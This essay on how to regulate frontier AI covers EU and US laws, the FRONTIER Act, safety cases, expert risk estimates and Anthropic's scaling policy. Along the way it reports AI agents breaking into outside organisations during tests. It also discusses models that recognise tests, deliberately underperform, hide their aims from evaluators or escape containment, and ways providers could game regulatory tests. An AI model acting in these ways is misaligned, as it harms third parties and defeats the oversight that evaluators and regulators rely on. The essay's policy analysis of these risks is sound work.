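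The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers smaller models than the American laws and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation. Developers of the riskiest models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to release a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Under this promise, a company without evidence of safety should hold its model back, but the company chooses the criteria and applies them itself. The European Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a model, but companies do not need its approval before release.

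### Mythos and "proven safe"

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems by itself. This alarmed the White House, which had spent the previous year opposing AI regulation. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which models with serious security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have created a precautionary default like the one for medicines.

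President Trump's early June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dropped the requirement and let companies choose whether to give the government early access to their models. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the next day, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump that AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as largely voluntary.

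Voluntary tests can produce good evidence, but a company can decline them or release its model after a bad result. On 12 June, officials used export controls to stop anyone who was not an American citizen from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The government can evidently move fast when it sees a threat to national security, but an export rule does little about misuse by Americans or about a model that escapes its developer's control.

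### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duties grow with the developer's size (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether it followed the plan. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether it had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A catastrophe means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage,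 through weapons, crimes the model commits without real human oversight, or loss of control.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. This cost-benefit test is weaker than the ALARP test for British oil platforms. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $500 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer could halve the risk for $1 billion. ALARP would require that precaution, because it would reduce the expected loss by 50 times its cost.

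A verifier who concluded that a catastrophe was imminent would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A lack of evidence would therefore favour the developer throughout. Unlike Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops, these orders would end unless officials kept showing that they were necessary.

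Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safety measures before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed a company to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, officials could not extend the law to it.

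The bill was still pending in early December 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own duties in the areas it covers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text has not appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could veto their bill.

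### Bills that would stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured tests, but the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

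Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the strictest rule. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

| Law or proposal | Status | If nobody has shown that a model is safe |
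|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 and New York RAISE Act | Signed in 2025 | The company may release it once it has met the disclosure rules |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Approved in 2026 | The company may release it, but must use an outside evaluator |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | A company that signed the code should hold it back, by its own criteria |
| US order of June 2026 | In force | The company may release it with or without government tests |
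| FRONTIER Act | Pending | The company may release it unless the government finds that catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending | The company may release it, and the government can stop it after an incident |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed | The company may not release it before government testing |
| California S.B. 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The company may release it unless the risk is unreasonable |

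Britain has no dedicated AI law. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British bill. Independent checks could become a condition of release, but an agreement on principles would still leave governments to decide who bears the burden of proof.

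### Why lawsuits are not enough

Where no law requires proof of safety, the main check on a developer is that its victims can sue. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan favoured this approach in 2024, when he thought detailed regulation might be premature. He still defends negligence lawsuits in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026), but argues that they are not enough on their own.

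The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason not to investigate its own model, because whatever it finds may help a future plaintiff. This incentive exists in every industry, but it matters more in AI, where the developers have most of the expertise and the worst dangers are poorly understood.

Lawsuits also deter too little when the harm exceeds what a company can pay, as Wiener noted. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. After an accident, a company facing bankruptcy may even take larger risks to try to earn enough to survive.

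Legislators could make directors personally liable, or impose extra damages on companies that had not hired independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must make developers investigate their models and let independent parties check the work. This conclusion supports the Illinois rule more than it supports a ban on release until safety is proven. The law can require a company to look for evidence without blocking its model when the evidence is poor.

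### What 272 experts expect

The case for stopping some releases depends more on how likely a catastrophe is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They used a Delphi study, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own, and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

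They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no new measures. With pragmatic and cost-effective efforts, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

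If the experts are right about dangerous capabilities, such measures would remove nearly ten percentage points of risk. Even if a catastrophe cost only $100 billion, that reduction would be worth almost $10 billion. But the experts did not assess particular measures, and each may have imagined a different set. Their answers support taking some action, but they do not show that a precautionary default would work better than audits or incident reports.

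The probabilities may also be too high. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to accept an invitation or nominate themselves. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, the ones that may concern them most, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though those estimates are for disasters that kill at least 800 million people.

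The study's threshold is much lower than that. The Fukushima accident would have counted as a catastrophe on cost alone. Even a tenth of the experts' figure for dangerous capabilities would be about a 2% chance in five years. By the rough estimate used earlier for Germany, ten average reactors have about a 0.7% chance of a major accident over the same period. So regulators could discount the survey heavily and still have reason to act.

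### Resilience, lost benefits and rivals

Some critics of strict defaults also expect AI to change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the models' abilities. They describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

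If they are right, governments may gain more from repairing vulnerable software and preparing for outbreaks than from controlling the release of models. Those defences would also work against models from developers that ignore the law. But building resilience takes time, and defenders may not have much once a model can find thousands of software flaws. A restricted release can give them a head start, so a temporary limit on a model may be part of building resilience.

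Delaying a frontier model postpones an unusually broad range of benefits, because one model can serve science, medicine and business at once. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes the choice as between "permissioned" and "permissionless" innovation. If a new model would bring benefits of $100 billion a year, a three-month delay costs $25 billion, and is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. If people can keep using an older model that provides 80% of those benefits, the delay costs $5 billion and the required reduction falls to 0.05 percentage points. A short test is therefore much easier to justify than an open-ended ban.

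Industry estimates of the cost of regulation need careful reading. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of testing a few frontier models.

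FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, warned that America could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China". Houchin was objecting to 50 different state laws, but the worry applies to any rule that slows only one country's developers. An American law can cover foreign models sold in America but cannot stop a foreign government from using them at home. The argument is strongest against long delays and weaker against tests a company can run while it prepares a release.

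Strict rules may also protect the largest firms from competition. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that inconsistent requirements could be especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A $100 million approval process would add 1% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion, and 10% to those of one that spends $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this by reserving its most demanding duties for the developers that spend the most, but a smaller company with a dangerous model would therefore not need a verifier.

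### Supervised trials

Some European companies and American commentators want an "innovation principle" to balance or replace the precautionary one. Its mild form requires officials to consider how a regulation would affect innovation. Kaivanto, in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the mild versions of both principles are compatible, because regulators can follow both by counting the losses from blocking a good technology as well as those from allowing a bad one. The strong versions conflict because each treats one kind of loss as too important to trade against anything else.

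Using the signal-detection theory from earlier work with Kwon, Kaivanto argues that the regulator should wait and watch unless one kind of error is far worse than the other. The width of the range in which waiting is best depends on how well the science distinguishes dangerous systems from safe ones. For people who think the science is worthless, that range disappears, and they want either a ban or full permission, depending on which error they fear more. This could explain why people who disagree about AI's dangers find it hard to compromise.

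In a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox, the regulator lets a company use its system for a limited time and with a limited number of people. This reduces the harm a mistake can do, and the regulator decides what to allow after seeing the results. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes.

The approach suits a tool such as one for screening loan applications, where a trial with 1,000 customers can reveal most of the likely faults. It suits frontier models less well, because a trial cannot rule out very rare dangers and a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all. The Hugging Face breach also began inside a company's own test. If a system can break out of the trial, limiting the number of users does not limit the damage, so regulators need evidence about containment before the trial starts.

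### Which way the errors have run

American regulators have rarely if ever blocked a model on safety grounds, so any mistakes they have made about releases have nearly all been false negatives, in which they failed to block a dangerous model. The main possible exception is the export directive of June 2026, because it also cut off foreigners who might have used the models to repair software.

Political pressure has mostly pushed the same way. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring published safety plans, and the bill then died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May, Colorado replaced a broader AI law with one that, according to a privacy group, removed many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase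 State AI Laws*, 2026). These events fit Steel's account of how influential parties delay precautions, though imperfectly, since some AI companies' leaders have warned of disaster and called for government supervision.

Pressure towards leniency does not prove that the results were too lenient. A model that nobody has shown to be safe may still be safe, and legislators may have rejected some bills because they were badly designed. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but this does not settle the matter, because people can overestimate rare dangers as well as underestimate them. The pressure could also shift towards strictness. Lawmakers introduced a shutdown bill only two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, and a worse incident might lead to a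 much harsher one.

Regulators could learn more without waiting for a catastrophe. Reports of small incidents would show whether companies control their models, just as leaks show whether operators control their oil platforms. Before each release, developers could also record how likely they think particular harms are, so that others can check those forecasts later. If a company holds a model back and later releases it widely, investigators could compare the harm it feared with what happened, allowing for any fixes made before the wide release.

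The most direct measure would be for outside evaluators to re-examine models already on sale and count how often the developer had missed a dangerous ability. If they checked 30 models and found no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 10%, but several mistakes would be strong evidence that companies' own assessments are too lenient. Evaluators would also have to examine models that companies or governments had held back, to learn whether assessments are sometimes too strict. The Illinois law could supply some of this evidence, because its evaluators will look at models whose developers also publish their own assessments.

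## Safety cases for frontier AI models

Legislators could put the burden of proof on AI developers, but that would work only if developers could meet it. In 2024 researchers proposed that developers write safety cases, as offshore operators do. A developer can argue fairly convincingly that a weak model lacks a dangerous ability. For the strongest models, developers increasingly need to show that a model with the ability will not do harm, which is much harder.

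### Two proposals from 2024

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four arguments a developer could make for a system's safety: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, that it would reliably behave well even where it could do harm, or that AI advisers at least as credible as human experts vouch for it. They expected developers to move through these arguments in that order as their systems improved. They rated 16 examples of such arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

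*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how companies and regulators could use safety cases. A regulator could just read them, or could require developers to get its approval before releasing a system, as British officials do for oil platforms. Either way, reviewers would assume that a system was unsafe until a convincing argument showed otherwise. Buhl and colleagues think this approach suits AI because developers know more than regulators and fixed rules would soon be out of date. They concede that outsiders may struggle to check long technical documents.

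The two papers give very different examples of the standard of proof. Clymer and colleagues use a limit of 0.1% on the chance of a catastrophe while a system is in use. Buhl and colleagues use a chance of one in 10 million a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a system in use for a year, the second limit is 10,000 times stricter. A developer could never prove from its safety record alone that it had met the second limit, because that would take about 30 million years of use without a disaster.

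### A case worked through

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot give serious help to someone trying to kill 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Under the two proposals, the developer would ask a "red team" of specialists to think like attackers and list the ways someone might use the model. The team would then design proxy tasks, which are safer substitutes chosen so that a model that fails them could not help with a real attack. With experts' advice, the developer would set a red line, in this example a score of 50% on the proxy tasks.

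The developer then tries to get the highest score it can by training the model on worked solutions to similar tasks, because ordinary questions may not bring out everything a model can do. It also adds a margin for improvements after release. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the margin covers some further training and a year of better prompts and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The scores below are invented.

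| | Score on the proxy tasks |
|---|---|
| Model as released | 20% |
| After training on worked solutions | 30% |
| With a year of better prompts and tools (+8 points) | 38% |
| With further training (+6 points) | 44% |
| Red line | 50% |

The model stays below the red line, so the argument holds until real improvements exceed the 14-point margin. The developer must then write a new case. Its next model might score 40% after training on worked solutions, or 54% with the same margin added. The developer could no longer argue that the model was unable to help. It would have to show that its safeguards prevented misuse, or withhold the model.

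Clymer and colleagues expect it to be hard to show that the red team is good enough, because it is unlikely to think of everything attackers will try. The inference from test scores to a probability is also weak. If there is a 1% chance that the experts put the red line in the wrong place, and a misplaced line would mean a yearly risk of one in 1,000, the overall yearly risk is at least one in 100,000 however well the model did in the tests. That is 100 times Buhl and colleagues' limit.

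### What developers and institutes have produced

Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since written sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues, who draw on safety engineering, criticize this work for concentrating on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, rather than because test planes didn't crash. They therefore want an AI safety case to begin before training, when developers might, for example, change the training methods to limit what a model learns about weapons.

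Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Clymer and colleagues about how to counter confirmation bias, which helped to spoil the Nimrod safety case. Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But that rejection is not evidence that risk cases fail, and someone who has to argue that a system is dangerous will at least look for dangers.

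Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies a similar method to real models. Its section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report gives four lines of evidence for this claim, including experience with earlier models and the company's own assessment of the current ones.

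The value of four lines of evidence depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. If each would miss a serious problem one time in five, and they fail independently, all four would miss it about one time in 600. If they fail together, because a model that hides its aims can defeat them all, they would miss it one time in five. The report acknowledges some possible shared causes of failure, including that models may have more hidden ability than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review of the argument by Anthropic's own model, Claude. This resembles the appeal to AI advisers, but Claude is not an independent judge of Claude models.

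### Why the evidence is weaker than for an oil platform

Offshore engineers know roughly how often valves fail and gas leaks, but no frontier model has caused a catastrophe to learn from. A record of smaller failures began to build up in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, several of which happened during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. If each break-in happened in a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000, and someone who reviewed only 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of finding one.

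An oil platform also stays much the same for years, but developers may replace a model within months. Evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one, and Anthropic warns in its report that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Tests cover only some of the ways people will use a model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. A test with 100,000 requests has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but a billion requests from users would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. Clymer and colleagues add that users may collectively put far more effort into bypassing a model's safeguards than the evaluators did.

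Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind will not help. A model might also deliberately score below its real ability. Training it on worked solutions offers some protection, and Clymer and colleagues treat failure after such training as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. There is no equally simple way to check whether good behaviour will last.

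### A theorem about enforceable rules

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove which rules regulators cannot enforce by making companies supply the evidence, even with good tests. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its system does in tests. The ideal scheme makes entry profitable for every provider that follows the rule and unprofitable for any that breaks it.

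Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists if and only if the test results that break the rule form a closed, convex set. In practice, any random mixture of failing systems must also fail. Lists of separate requirements usually violate that condition.

Suppose a rule requires a service to block more than 95% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 95% about hacking. One system blocks 100% of the biology requests and 92% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Both systems fail, but a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random will block 96% of each kind and pass without improving either system. This is a problem if attackers can recognise the system that is weaker against their requests and direct them to it.

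From the outside, this provider looks the same as one with a single system that blocks 96% of both kinds. To exclude the mixture, the regulator must reject every result that a mixture of failing systems could produce. An equal mix of a system that blocks 100% of the first kind and 95% of the second with a system that does the reverse would block 97.5% of each, so a provider with equal scores would need more than 97.5% to pass, and an honest provider that blocked 97% of both kinds would be rejected.

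The regulator could instead set one minimum for the average of the two scores, which satisfies the theorem. But then a provider could make up for weak protection against hacking with strong protection against biological weapons. For catastrophic harms, most people would want strong protection against both. A regulator that relies on test results therefore has to accept either this loophole or some false positives.

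The theorem assumes that the regulator sees only how a system behaves. An evaluator inside the company could notice that the company was switching between two systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as employees. The theorem also assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

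### How much testing to demand

European law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues explain what this means for AI in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, 2026). The regulator must learn enough about the risk from a test to justify running it. No equally informative test may burden the company less, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

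One proposal is to start with tests that take little effort and move to harder ones only when necessary. To find out whether a model could help someone discover and exploit unknown software flaws, an evaluator might first show it the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even this is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. One that passes goes on to a test closer to a security expert's work, and then perhaps to a larger and more realistic set of flaws.

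Giving the full test only to models that pass a cheaper first test can save a lot of money. If the first test costs $10,000 and the full one $1 million, and eight models in ten fail the first, testing ten models costs $2.1 million instead of $10 million. The saving is smaller for the most capable models, which will mostly pass the early tests. A model that deliberately failed an easy test could avoid the harder ones.

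European officials must also follow the precautionary principle, and Mougan and colleagues reconcile the two by having evaluators keep testing until they are confident enough in their risk estimate. Doubt leads to more testing instead of automatic permission. But they acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to measure how informative a test is or to weigh that against its burden. Regulators therefore still have to judge when to stop, much as American nuclear companies had to judge when a radiation dose was low enough.

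### Company frameworks and Anthropic's change of policy

Some companies have adopted precautionary defaults voluntarily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, covers 12 companies' policies. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. But each company judges its own evidence and can rewrite its policy.

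Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

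Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Whether this is true depends on how much of the careful developer's business would move to its rivals. Suppose Anthropic's models serve a third of the market and add 0.2% to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, while two rivals with a third each add 0.4%. If risk grows in proportion to use, a pause by Anthropic raises the total only if more than half of its customers' use moves to the rivals. This calculation leaves out any change in the rivals' pace of development. They might slow down once a leading competitor had stopped, or speed up to take its place.

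Under the new policy, Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has that lead. If all its close competitors can make such arguments, it will at least match their precautions. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little to tell whether these conditions apply. When rivals are close and their safety is doubtful, it now decides case by case instead of following its earlier default.

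In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. But he argues that the company broke promises others had relied on, and that this will make future agreements between companies and governments harder. This is a real harm, because a voluntary default helps slow a race only if rivals expect the company to keep it.

In November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, were not yet good enough. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may extend the delay. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a model in September over its researchers' safety concerns.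 Competition has therefore not stopped companies from making short voluntary pauses. The pauses may also cost companies less than they fear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, though a single day's trading is weak evidence.

Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, less than a quarter as long. The difference may partly reflect caution about an untested idea, but it also suggests how much longer a company would wait if its rivals had to do the same. Amodei considers voluntary commitments insufficient and wants regulators to be able to stop a model that does not meet safety requirements.

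### A ban or a rubber stamp

A law that required safety cases would amount to a ban on powerful models if it set the maximum risk at one in 10 million a year, because no developer could meet that standard. If the standard were loose enough for every developer to meet, the regulator would certify whatever companies chose to build.

Some supporters of a strict standard would accept a ban because they think nobody should release a system whose safety cannot be shown. A ban is easier to defend for mirror bacteria, which nobody needs, than for frontier models, which people already use widely. But a strict standard need not stop all use, because a safety case covers a particular use in a particular setting. A developer that could not justify releasing a model to everyone might still justify giving it to a few security firms for three months. Limiting the release would help less if the main danger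 were that the model might escape during the developer's own tests.

Regulators could also set the limit by weighing a model's benefits against the harm it might cause, as economists have done for drug trials. A model that would bring benefits of $100 billion but might cause a $10 trillion disaster would break even at a risk of one in 100. A limit of one in 10,000 would be 100 times stricter than that, but 1,000 times looser than one in 10 million. Reviewers would still have to rely on judgment, because current tests cannot reliably tell a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 100.

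A standard can also loosen without a decision to relax it. Anthropic's policy allows a decision to rest partly on "marginal" risk, which is judged relative to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Its board must then approve the reasoning. This approach makes sense for a single company, but if ten successive releases each raised the existing risk by 10%, the total would grow to about 2.6 times the original. A regulator could prevent this by measuring every release against a fixed limit.

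Regulators can also test whether reviewers are approving bad cases. They could have engineers train models with hidden flaws and write ordinary safety cases for them, then count how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers caught 18 out of 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as 28%, which is too high for a regulator to rely on review alone. But the regulator would know roughly how often its reviewers approve flawed models. Anthropic already promises in its policy to run adversarial tests of its own auditing methods. For a legal standard, somebody other than the developer would have to choose the flaws.
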